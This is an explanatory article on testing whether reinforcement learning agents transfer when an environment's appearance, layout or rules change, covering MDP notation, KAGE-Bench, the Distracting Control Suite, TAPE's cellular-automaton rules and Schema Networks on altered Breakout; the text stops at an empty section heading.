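# Evaluating transfer in reinforcement learning by changing an environment's surface and keeping its rules

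## What are surface changes and underlying rules in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, rather than from examples that people have labelled. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and steer robots and, more recently, to improve language models at tasks with many steps. A program can score highly without having learned how its environment works. It may have memorised a route, or learned to look for a colour that happened to mark the right spot. One way to test for this is to change how the environment looks, or how its parts are arranged or named, while keeping its rules the same, and see whether the program still succeeds.

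The test depends on a distinction between an environment's surface and its rules. The distinction is sometimes obvious, but it can also depend on what the program can see or how the experimenter chose to describe the environment. For example, a robot might be in a corridor with a closed door at the far end. Pulling a lever on the wall opens the door, and the robot's designers reward it for getting through.

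### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The program that controls the robot is the agent, the learner that acts. The corridor, the lever and the door make up the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as rolling forward or pulling. The environment responds with a new observation and a single number, the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this cycle for robots, with the reward signal defining the agent's goal. Suppose the robot earns 1 for passing through the door and 0 at every other step. It isn't told that levers open doors, so it has to discover this by trial and error.

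The agent's policy is its mapping from what it observes to what it does, and learning means adjusting that mapping. One run, from the starting position until the robot gets through or time runs out, is an episode. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

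Discounting favours reaching a reward in fewer steps. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

The standard mathematical description of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP as five parts, M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of possible states; in the corridor, a state records where the robot is, where the lever is and whether the door is open. A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. R is the reward function, and p gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state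 and action. T and R together are the rules, or mechanics.

A camera does not show the robot the state itself, so the partially observable MDP adds a set of observations and a function φ that turns states into observations. The state, now latent, consists of the facts that determine what happens next, however the environment displays them. Murphy notes that one image of a door could come from many different places in a building, each calling for a different action. More relevant here, one latent state can also produce many images, depending on the paint and the light. Paint is a surface feature because it affects φ but not T or R.

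### Many instances of one environment

A test of this kind needs at least two versions of the corridor, so it also needs a way to describe a family of related MDPs. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) proposed one in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, with website visitors in mind. A visitor's age, location and device affect behaviour but stay fixed during a visit. Hallak et al. called such fixed facts the context, c, and defined a function that maps each context to its own MDP, M(c). All of these MDPs have the same states and actions.

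Kirk and colleagues adapted the idea to generalisation. In their version, the context c can set the starting states, the transitions, the rewards and the observation function, and it must not change within an episode. Each value of c specifies one instance. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games from OpenAI, c is the random seed from which the game builds a level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 seeds and test it on the full range. For the robot, c might list the colour of the walls and the position of the lever.

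Let J(π, C) stand for the average return of policy π over a set of contexts C. The generalisation gap is then

GenGap(π) = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts).

If the robot gets through the door in 95 of 100 training corridors and 60 of 100 repainted ones, the gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, with a reward of 1 per success and no discounting.

The gap between training and test performance can be misleading on its own. A robot that moves at random fails about equally often everywhere, so its gap is close to zero. The test corridors may also be easier or harder than the training ones, in which case part of the gap comes from the corridors rather than the robot. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. They add that someone about to deploy a robot might prefer a slightly weaker policy with a small gap, because its behaviour in training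 better predicts its behaviour after deployment.

What counts as one instance depends partly on how the experimenter describes the environment. If the robot starts each episode at a random spot, that can be described as one corridor with a random start or as many corridors with fixed starts. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, point out that whether an agent is accused of memorising depends on the description chosen. An agent that succeeds on only a few random seeds of one environment fails to generalise across seeds, while an agent that succeeds on every seed but fails in a similar environment fails to generalise across environments.

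### Which alterations change the rules?

Repaint the corridor, and only φ changes. The lever still opens the door, and the same movements still get the robot through.

Moving the lever to the opposite wall changes only the starting state if the state includes the lever's position and the rule is written as "pulling the lever when it is within reach opens the door". If the rule were written as "pulling at the seven-metre mark opens the door", the move would require a change to T. The first description is the natural one, and under it the rules stay the same.

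Renaming the actions is harder to classify. Suppose command 3 makes the robot pull and command 4 makes it push, and someone swaps the numbers. The lever, the door and the motors work as before, and anyone with the new numbering could easily translate the old policy. But for the robot, which doesn't have the new numbering, command 3 now does something else, and until it has tried the command it cannot distinguish a new label from a new mechanism. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues, the swap counts as a change to T, while a wholly new set of action names does not fit, since their definition keeps the set of actions fixed. Renaming is easier to handle for an agent that reads its options as text. If "tug" replaces "pull", the agent observes the new name and can use its ordinary meaning to infer what the action does. Kirk and colleagues call the ability to cope when synonyms replace familiar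 components "substitutivity", a term from research on language.

Finally, the rules themselves would change if pulling the lever locked the door and pushing it opened the door. A robot that had learned the old rule perfectly would pull the lever and fail, so its failure would be no evidence that it had not learned the old rule.

Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality offers a check for such cases. It requires that some single policy be optimal in every training and test instance. New wall textures satisfy it. Their counterexample uses simulated robots whose observations contain only joint positions and velocities. If an experimenter changes gravity, a policy that reacts to one observation at a time cannot be optimal in both settings, because the best actions differ and the observation doesn't show which setting applies. The reversed lever and the swapped command numbers violate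 the principle in the same way. This is a good reason to treat the swapped numbers differently from a coat of paint, even though they don't change the environment's mechanics.

These cases, with one addition, give five kinds of change.

| Kind of change | In the corridor | What differs formally | Same rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering | New paint, dimmer light | The observation function φ | Yes |
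| Layout or starting position | The lever hangs on the other wall | The starting state | Yes, but the correct actions differ |
| Removal or decoupling of a cue | A lamp above the lever goes out, or hangs elsewhere | φ or the starting state | Yes, if the lamp has no effect on the door |
| Labels of actions and objects | "Tug" replaces "pull", or two commands swap numbers | The names through which the agent reads or acts | Yes, after translation |
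| Dynamics or reward | Pulling locks the door, or the reward is for staying inside | T or R | No |

Suppose every training corridor also has a cue, a green lamp that glows above the lever. The lamp doesn't affect the door, but heading for the green light and pulling the lever works every time. The lamp offers a shortcut because it predicts the right action in training without being part of the rule the designers had in mind. An experimenter can remove the lamp, or decouple it by leaving it lit but moving it away from the lever. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists such cues among the possible causes of failure in new levels, since an agent can overfit to a misleading signal that correlates with progress in training but does not carry over.

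Removing a cue is safe only if the agent doesn't need it. In a dark corridor, the lamp might be the only thing that makes the lever visible, so switching it off would remove the shortcut but also hide the lever. Irpan and Song require that a policy receive all the information it needs to choose the best action, which rules out that version of the test.

Kirk and colleagues sort variation somewhat differently, into state, observation, dynamics and reward, with no separate category for cues or labels. Of the 55 environments they catalogued, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and many varied several of these at once. They attribute the imbalance largely to engineering effort, since redrawing or rearranging a simulated world is easier than building one with adjustable physics.

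### Why layout is a borderline case

A rendering change doesn't alter the correct sequence of actions. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) prove that, for policies without memory, such a change can affect the return only through the actions the policy picks. A layout change can also affect the return by changing which actions succeed. With the lever on the other wall, the robot has to turn where it used to go straight, so a successful policy must produce a sequence of actions it may never have produced before. Layout changes are therefore a stricter test of whether the agent has learned a rule, but their results are harder to interpret.

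One reason is that moving the lever can make the task harder. Suppose the move lengthens the shortest route from 15 steps to 17. By Murphy's arithmetic, even a flawless robot's return drops from 0.86 to 0.84, with no failure of learning. The lever might also now be around a corner, where the robot has to search for it. A robot that fails there may know what levers do but be poor at searching. Counting successes instead of discounted return removes the small effect of the longer route, but not the larger effect of the search.

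Generated game levels tend to change several things at once. Cherepanov and colleagues observe that a performance gap on Procgen mixes the effects of new appearance and new scene composition, so nobody can tell which of the two caused it.

### Three senses of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for three different measurements. One is zero-shot transfer, which is performance in the changed environment without further training. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as having "zero practice shots". Kirk and colleagues adopt a strict version that forbids even collecting data from the test instances beforehand.

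To test transfer after further training, researchers let the robot practise in the new corridor and measure how well or how quickly it recovers. The result means little without a second robot trained there from scratch, since the new practice might account for all of the improvement. Jeen made this kind of comparison with agents that learn from recorded data. After 250,000 learning steps, agents that had first trained on a smaller dataset did no better than agents that trained from scratch.

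Learning within an episode falls between the two. A policy with memory can pull the lever and, if the door stays shut, push instead, without any change to its parameters. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) trained agents to infer hidden properties such as gravity from a short history of observations and actions. They report scores up to 96.4 per cent higher than those of agents without that ability. They count this as zero-shot, and Kirk and colleagues also allow it if the adaptation happens within a single episode.

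So an agent can get a good zero-shot score either by using a rule it learned in training or by working the rule out during the test, which makes it hard to tell what training taught it. Recording the robot's first attempt at the lever separately from its later ones would help distinguish the two.

### What a training score leaves open

These measurements are necessary because a training score does not show how the agent earned it. Atari games provided a clear early example. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explained that the standard Atari test platform was fully deterministic, meaning that each game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same results. An agent could therefore reach a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, without responding to the screen. The paper proposed "sticky actions", which add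 randomness to the platform so that a fixed sequence no longer works reliably.

Agents that do look at the screen can have a similar problem. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on a single level of a Zelda game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random policy on other levels. In 2026, Cherepanov and colleagues still found that a new background was often enough to make a standard image-based agent's success rate collapse.

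A training score depends only on what the policy does in the situations that training produces. Two policies that act alike in those situations earn the same score, even if they would act differently elsewhere. Longer training in the same situations does not help, because it supplies more of the same evidence. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) describes this as missing information, because a limited set of training conditions turns even a fully observed environment into a partially observed one at test time. For example, training a robot only among grey walls provides no evidence about whether the colour matters to the task. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) goes further and calls zero-shot generalisation from a few contexts impossible without prior knowledge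 or some known structure that links the instances.

Three robots could all get perfect scores in the grey corridor using different strategies. The first repeats a memorised sequence, "forward seven times, pull, forward three times". The second heads for the green lamp and pulls whatever is underneath it. The third finds the lever by sight and pulls it. Repainting the walls may well affect none of them, and it cannot affect the first, which ignores the camera. Moving the lever and its lamp together makes the first robot fail but not the second. The second fails only when the lamp is separated from the lever, because it then pulls at the bare wall under the lamp.

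## How is a test built so that only the surface changes?

Repainting the robot's corridor without changing anything else is harder than it sounds. A simulator may, for example, keep the wall colour and the strength of gravity in the same settings file. Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to change one thing at a time, and its construction shows how such a test works.

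### Fixing the game and choosing one thing to repaint

KAGE-Bench uses a small side-scrolling platform game. The agent sees one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels at a time and can press left, right and jump in any combination. It earns reward for covering new ground and loses some for jumping, standing still and each step taken. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the agent succeeds if it travels a distance of 490.

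The designer first has to keep the transitions and the reward the same. The game has 93 adjustable parameters. Many affect only how the game is drawn, but others set gravity, friction or the force of a jump, so changing a parameter can also change the rules. To ensure that only the surface changes, the benchmark pairs training and test configurations that have the same transition and reward functions.

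The two configurations then differ along one of six axes of appearance: the agent's look, the background, distractors (extra figures and shapes with no effect on play), lighting effects, filters over the whole picture, and the colour of the platforms. The last axis is called "layout" in the benchmark, although the platforms stay where they are.

One pair changes both shape and colour, turning a teal circle into a pink line, although Cherepanov and colleagues describe each pair as changing exactly one parameter. Other pairs change only the shape or only the colour, so a reader can still compare the effects. Success fell by 30% with a new shape, 14% with a new colour and 31% with both.

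### Why a new picture amounts to a new policy

The theorem that Cherepanov and colleagues prove, that new artwork can affect the return only through the agent's actions, has an exact form. Let ξ stand for the visual configuration, and let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game shows image o when the latent state is s. The agent's policy π(a | o) gives the probability of action a after image o. Averaging over the images that a state can produce gives the induced state policy:

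π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s), summed over all images o.

An agent's induced policy gives the probability of each action in each latent state, averaged over the images the agent might see there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent one step from a gap jumps with probability 0.95 under the training artwork. A flickering light then makes half of the frames bright and half dark, and the agent jumps with probability 0.99 when it sees a bright frame and 0.71 when it sees a dark one. Under the induced policy, it now jumps with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.85, so it plays worse at the gap even though the agent has not changed.

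The theorem is that running the policy π in the repainted game gives the same expected return as running π_ξ directly in the underlying game M, where the agent would see the latent state itself:

J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M).

The proof is based on a single step of play. The game samples an image from the current state, the policy samples an action from the image, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The image can therefore affect the future only through the action, so averaging over images doesn't change the probability of any sequence of states and actions, or of anything computed from those sequences, including distance travelled and success. The difference between an agent's training and test scores is therefore exactly the difference between the scores of two induced policies playing the same game.

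This version of the theorem covers only reactive policies, which choose each action from the current observation. An agent with memory may act differently on two visits to the same latent state because it saw different images on the way there, so no single π_ξ(a | s) describes it. The same reasoning covers agents with memory if the induced policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions, because changing the visuals still doesn't change the transitions or the reward. The main agent in KAGE-Bench sees a single frame and has no memory, so this version applies to it.

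Small changes in an induced policy can have large effects on success. In a level with ten gaps where one miss ends the attempt, an agent that clears each gap with probability 0.95 completes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its attempts. At 0.85 per gap, it completes only about 20%. The average number of gaps cleared before the first miss falls by 40%, from 7.6 to 4.6, so an experimenter who recorded only distance would miss that the completion rate had dropped by two thirds.

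### Easy pairs and more than one score

KAGE-Bench contains 34 pairs. Cherepanov and colleagues chose them after a pilot sweep with a standard agent, which processes images with a convolutional neural network and learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). They trained the agent and checked which visual parameters lowered its performance, but deliberately kept some pairs that had little effect.

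The easy pairs are sanity checks. In one, the agent trains without distractors and is then tested with characters drawn from 27 different sets of artwork. Its success rate was 0.80 both before and after the change. A result like this shows that the agent can play and that switching to a test configuration doesn't lower scores by itself. Without it, a fault in the test could explain a collapse on the harder pairs.

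KAGE-Bench trained ten agents for each pair, each from a different random seed and for 25 million steps. The 340 training runs took about 500 hours on graphics processors. The number of seeds matters because training is erratic. In all nine filter pairs, the agents trained on the same unfiltered game, yet the average training success of each pair's ten agents ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. Several pairs had an average of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect agents and one that never learned would produce. Comparing one group's test score with another group's training score could therefore show a gap even if changing the surface had no effect. KAGE-Bench avoids this by evaluating the same agents on both halves of a pair throughout training, although it then reports each agent's best value on each measure, which has its own problems.

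The benchmark records return, distance and success together because each can mislead on its own. Most of the reward is for moving forward, so return can fall only slightly when an agent stops finishing levels. Success can make a poor policy look good, since a policy that holds down right and jump without looking at the screen succeeds in 59% of episodes, despite a very poor return.

### Which changes did the damage?

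The table gives the averages for each axis. The relative fall is the drop in success divided by the success in training, whereas the generalisation gap is the drop without the division.

| Axis | Pairs | Success in training | Success in test | Relative fall in success | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 21% |
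| Platform colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2% |

Filters reduced success the most, but they reduced distance much less. For example, removing all colour from the picture cut success from 1.00 to 0.02, while the agents still covered 87% of their former distance. The strict finishing line partly explains this difference. A perfect run covers about 500 units in the 500 available steps, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps fails. Most of these agents could evidently still run to the right, but no longer precisely enough to avoid delays, so the success column exaggerates the breakdown.

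The ranking of the axes is less reliable than the individual results. No common unit measures both a hue shift of 180 degrees and the addition of four lights, and milder filters would have moved the filter axis down the table. The figure for platform colour comes from a single change, cyan to red. Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating the order as universal, since other agents may fail on other axes.

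The distractor average covers an especially wide range of results. Characters that the agent passed in the level had little effect, but seven moving distractors with the agent's shape and colour reduced success from 0.75 to 0.06. The agent may have lost track of which shape it was controlling, and a single frame may not contain enough information to tell.

A surface change can hide information the agent needs even when the transitions and rewards stay fixed, and Irpan and Song require that the agent still receive that information. One filter pair darkens the edges of the screen with a strength of 10, although a note in the benchmark's configuration file gives the expected range as roughly 0 to 1. A designer can check for lost information by training a second agent on the test picture. If that agent learns to play well, the information was there and the first agent failed to use it.

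### Black backgrounds, picture backgrounds and augmentation

Almost none of the ten background pairs came close to the background average of 53.3%. Agents trained on plain black did much worse on every other background, with success falling from 0.90 to 0.07 on purple, 0.01 on random noise and 0.06 on a collection of 128 pictures. Agents trained on three pictures had a success rate of 0.77 on those pictures and 0.78 on a new one. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds had an intermediate drop, from 0.80 to 0.65, when tested on purple, lime and indigo.

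Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that more visual diversity in training shrinks the gap. That fits the data, but variety across episodes cannot fully explain the result, because agents trained on one picture also did well on a new one (0.94 and 0.85). A detailed picture gives an agent a reason to separate the platforms from what lies behind them, which a black background never does. In this game the picture also normally scrolls at its own speed, so different parts of it appear behind the same kind of platform. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, however, because the picture-trained agents faced another picture, whereas the black-trained agents also faced flat colours and noise.

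Data augmentation adds variety by altering the training images at random, so that the agent sees more appearances than the game provides. Cherepanov and colleagues tested one version on eight of the hardest pairs, pasting randomly coloured blocks over parts of each image. All eight groups of agents now reached a training success of 1.00, and test results improved on seven of the eight pairs. Test success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven look-alike shapes and from 0.04 to 0.23 with four extra lights, but only from 0.01 to 0.03 under the hue shift.

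On the eighth pair, which changed the platforms from cyan to red, augmentation reduced test success from 0.32 to 0.04. The agents may have learned to ignore solid blocks of unexpected colour, which a red platform resembles. This explanation is a guess, but the result shows that augmentation does not always improve transfer.

Other augmentations crop the image or shift it sideways. Agents trained with these methods never learned the game, with a training success of about 0.01, so their results can't be used to assess transfer. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that the agent needs exact screen positions to judge distances and time its jumps. Choosing an augmentation means assuming that the features it changes are only surface, and that assumption apparently fails for screen position in this game.

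### Older tests changed more at once

By contrast, random cropping was close to indispensable in an earlier family of tests built on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker or a pole on a cart, that an agent learns to move. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) moves the camera, recolours the objects and projects videos onto the background, but leaves the physics unchanged. Each change has a strength between 0 and 1 and can either stay constant during an episode or vary from frame to frame.

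Because the strength is adjustable, the experimenter can measure how much change an agent tolerates. The best agents of the time, trained without distractions, lost half of their score at a colour strength of 0.6. The same drop occurred at a camera strength of 0.2, which allows the viewpoint to swing by up to 18 degrees along each angle, and at a background strength below 0.1, when the video was only a faint overlay on the original scene.

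Stone and colleagues also trained agents with the distractions present, the control for lost information described above. This training helped with camera movement and especially with backgrounds, but hardly with colours. To set a baseline for the lowest scores, they turned the camera around so that the agent saw nothing relevant. With all three changes at medium strength and in motion, the 2021 agents scored barely better than this blind baseline.

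Their most useful result for test design is that combined changes lower scores more than the separate effects predict. One of their agents kept 84% of its score when only the camera moved, 93% when only the colours changed and 83% when only the background changed. If these effects were independent, the agent should have kept 0.84 × 0.93 × 0.83, or about 65%, under all three together, but it kept 33%. The combined result fell below the product in all 16 comparisons. Testing one axis at a time shows which change causes a failure, but it overestimates how well an agent will do when the light, viewpoint and scenery change together.

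The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, from Hansen and Wang's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), uses the same simulated bodies in a simpler design. The agent trains in one fixed scene and then faces four test sets, two with random colours and two with video backgrounds. The colour tests repaint the agent's body, the floor and the background all at once. The easier video test replaces only the sky, while the harder one replaces everything behind the agent, including the floor. On the walking task, an agent trained with random cropping alone scored 606 out of a possible 1,000 in the easier video test and 56 in the harder one. The missing floor and the extra clutter could each have contributed to the drop.

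Methods have since improved a lot on this benchmark. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) left out the easier colour test as already solved. In July 2026, the method in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) scored between 849 and 984 on the five tasks of the harder colour test, and between 444 and 895 on the harder video test. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), another method scored 920 on the walking task of the same video test, but only 490 on spinning an object with a finger, where a rival scored 910. So for most tasks some method now copes with the hardest backgrounds, but the best method varies by task.

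These scores are consistent with the collapses in KAGE-Bench. The scores come from methods designed to withstand changes of appearance, often by blending photographs into the training images, while the main KAGE-Bench agent is a plain one used as a probe.

Newer protocols separate the bundled changes. *VIGOR* (2026) divides the visual changes to the control suite into seven categories, each with two levels of difficulty. *StarWM* (2026) includes a background video that plays in its natural order and a variant designed to separate the effect of clutter in the picture from the effect of its motion. This matters for agents that learn by predicting what comes next, because a smoothly moving video is predictable and may attract their attention even though their actions can't influence it. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* instead presents the sliding-tile puzzle with pictures from a collection of any size,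 so the experimenter can make the images more varied without changing the puzzle's rule.

Procedurally generated games such as CoinRun and Procgen offer far more variety than a set of hand-made pairs, but they change the layout as well as the artwork.

### Changing the rule behind an unchanged surface

Repainting the corridor will not expose a robot that repeats a memorised sequence of movements. To test whether an agent responds to the rules, an experimenter can change them while keeping the form of the agent's observations and actions the same.

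*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) builds such a test from cellular automata, which are systems of cells that update by a fixed rule. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, with its ends joined. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then every cell updates at once according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent has to turn the whole row to 0 within 32 steps. It sees the row and the time, but not the rule, which stays the same during an episode and changes between episodes.

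Two of the 256 rules show how the same action on the same observation can lead to opposite results. Rule 204 keeps every cell's value, and rule 51 switches every cell to the opposite value. Suppose the row contains a single 1 and the agent flips it. Rule 204 then leaves a row of zeros, so the agent wins, while rule 51 produces a row of ones, which is as far from the goal as possible.

Pan trained seven kinds of agent on one set of rules and tested them on 30 others, with 20 random seeds for each kind. Success was low to begin with, between 6.2% and 8.2% on the training rules, and fell to between 3.6% and 5.6% on the new ones. The drop of two to three percentage points looks small, but it amounts to roughly a third of the original success or more. (Pan also reports how far the row was from the goal at the end. In these results that distance equals one minus the success rate to three decimal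 places, so it adds nothing.)

To provide a comparison for these low scores, Pan gave a simple planning program the true rule and let it try 512 random sequences of eight actions before each move. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. This is not an upper limit, because a planner with more computing time could do better. On a smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps, Pan found every rule solvable.

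Of the 30 test rules, 22 are chaotic, meaning that they produce irregular patterns that are hard to steer. In a separate check with one episode per rule, even a planner that knew the rules solved none of the chaotic ones. Part of the agents' drop in performance may therefore come from the difficulty of the test rules rather than their unfamiliarity. The same problem arises when a test corridor is longer than the training corridor.

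Irpan and Song identified the more basic difficulty, which is that a reactive agent cannot tell rule 204 from rule 51 by looking at the row, so no single reactive policy can be optimal under both. An agent can do well only by working out the rule from what its actions do. Pan built a program that does this explicitly. It keeps a list of candidate rules with a probability for each, updates the probabilities after every step, and chooses actions partly to learn which rule applies. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes on training rules and 20.2% on new ones, far above the learned agents and slightly above the planner that knew the rule. Inferring the rule clearly helps, although the program still did worse on new rules.

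Pan regards visual tests and rule-change tests as complementary. In the corridor, an experimenter can repaint the walls to find out whether a robot depends on their being grey, but has to reverse the lever to find out whether the robot experiments and notices the result or only applies the rule it learned in training.

The robot that memorised the sequence and the robot that learned the original rule both pass the first test and fail the second. To tell them apart, the experimenter also needs to change the layout.

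## What happens when an agent trained on one fixed game meets an altered version?

Breakout is well suited to testing changes in layout because its parts are easy to rearrange. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top, and scores points by knocking out bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, moved the paddle, added an obstacle and rearranged the bricks, then tested whether agents trained on the ordinary game could play the new versions without more training. A standard deep-learning agent of the time mostly could not. Later tests on many more Atari games have also found large drops in score, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which changes the experimenters chose and what they compared the scores with.

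### Five altered versions of Breakout

In the "offset paddle" version, the paddle sits a few pixels higher than in the original game. In "middle wall", an obstacle in the centre of the screen forces the agent to aim around it. Both versions change the layout but keep the rules.

In the "Random target" variation of Breakout, when the ball hits any brick in a group, the whole group vanishes and reappears somewhere else. This changes a small part of the transition function, because bricks don't reappear in a new place after a hit in ordinary Breakout. Kansky and colleagues describe all their variations as sharing the same dynamics, which is true of the ball and the paddle but not of these bricks.

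"Juggling" has no bricks and launches three balls so that a perfect player could keep them all up. Each ball follows the old rules. The player earns no points and is penalized for dropping a ball, so the best possible score is 0.

"Half negative bricks" has its own training game, in which hitting a brick of any of six colours earns a point and hitting one of two other colours loses a point. The colours appear in random positions during training. In the test, the good bricks fill one half of the wall and the bad bricks fill the other, so an agent that has learned what the colours mean should aim for the good half.

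Kansky and colleagues compared A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a leading algorithm at the time, with their own design, the Schema Network. A3C trains a neural network to turn images directly into actions. A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect and uses them to plan. The table gives average scores per episode.

| Version | Same rules as in training? | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
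|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | 36.33 |
| Offset paddle | Yes | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | Yes | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random target | Not entirely | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | Yes, with more balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Half negative bricks | Yes | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

The Schema Network played almost as well with a wall in the way as without one, and it played the juggling version nearly perfectly. Even its score on standard Breakout is a transfer result, because it trained on a smaller game called Mini Breakout. A3C averaged less than one point when the paddle was shifted by a few pixels, although its scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.

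### Why the Schema Network transferred

A Schema Network starts from a list of objects rather than an image. Each object, or part of one, has attributes that are either on or off, such as belonging to a brick or being at a certain position. A schema is a rule that turns an attribute on at the next step, or predicts a reward, if all of its conditions hold now. The conditions can include the attributes of neighbouring objects and the agent's own action. Several schemas can predict the same event, and any one of them is enough. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", the next value x′ of an attribute is

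x′ = φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ∨ … ∨ Λ, with each schema φ = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ …

The c's are conditions, and Λ covers an object that stays in place because no schema predicts a move. Keeping the causes separate lets the network work backwards from a reward. It predicts forward to find the soonest reward that seems reachable, then searches for actions that would produce it. That search accounts for an obstacle in the middle of the screen.

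The network also applies each schema at every position on the screen, so a rule about the ball meeting the paddle, learned at one height, holds at any height. Kansky and colleagues therefore built in much of the ability that the offset paddle tests. This is legitimate, since Chapman and colleagues concluded that an agent needs some prior knowledge or known structure to generalise from a few contexts. But it makes the experiment clearer evidence of the value of the right assumptions than of what agents without them have learned.

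Kansky and colleagues also trained Progressive Networks, which extend A3C by freezing what was learned in one game and adding a new network for the next. After 100,000 frames of training on standard Breakout, these networks still needed considerable time to learn the middle-wall version, while the Schema Network did not need to learn anything new.

### Did A3C get the same information?

The Schema Network received objects as input, while A3C normally has to find them in the pixels. To make the comparison fairer, Kansky and colleagues trained a second set of A3C agents with 34 input channels added to the image's three colour channels. Four of the added channels marked the kind of shape each pixel belonged to, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle.

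The extra information raised A3C's average with the offset paddle from 0.60 to 11.10 and more than halved its losses in juggling. It made no real difference with the middle wall or the random target, so difficulty in detecting the objects can explain only part of A3C's failure. The two designs still used the information differently, since A3C had to learn from examples that a paddle works the same way everywhere.

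Other parts of the comparison are weaker. There is no A3C score for standard Breakout, the game it trained on, so readers cannot calculate its generalisation gap or check how well it had learned the original. A3C trained for 200,000 frames, twice as many as the Schema Network but very few for Atari research, where 200 million steps is common. However, the averaging in the main transfer test favours A3C, because its figures average the best two of five training runs, while those for the Schema Network average all five.

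The half-negative-bricks test avoids some of these problems, because both agents trained for 200,000 frames, until their performance levelled off. A3C with object information still scored only 1.55, which suggests that it hardly preferred the good bricks. But both agents' scores varied by several points from episode to episode, so this difference is less striking than the others.

### Editing a game while it runs

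Commercial Atari games are harder to alter than purpose-built versions of Breakout, because researchers have only the finished program. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by overwriting chosen bytes of working memory while the game runs. The method relies on the simplicity of the Atari 2600 console, which had just 128 bytes of working memory to hold values such as the position of each car in the road-crossing game Freeway. To stop a car, HackAtari can keep writing the same position into the byte that stores it, and the game then draws the car in that place on every frame.

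Some edits change only the colours of objects and leave the rules intact. Others change the gameplay, and many of these change the rules. In Freeway, for example, an edit can stop the traffic. In Pong, an edit can make the opponent easier to beat, which disrupts agents that use its paddle as a cue.

A colour edit can also hide something the agent needs to see. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on all 25 combinations of the five paddle colours and five brick colours that HackAtari offers for Breakout. One of the colours is black, and a black paddle would be invisible against Breakout's black background. An agent that failed with a black paddle might have failed only because it could not see the paddle.

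Repainting the bricks also changes many pixels at once, which could itself hurt an agent's performance. The experiment in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls for this by recolouring the bricks in one condition, and the score display and the wall above the bricks in another, so that a similar number of pixels changes each time. If an agent does worse only when the bricks are recoloured, the number of changed pixels cannot be the reason.

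### How far the scores fell

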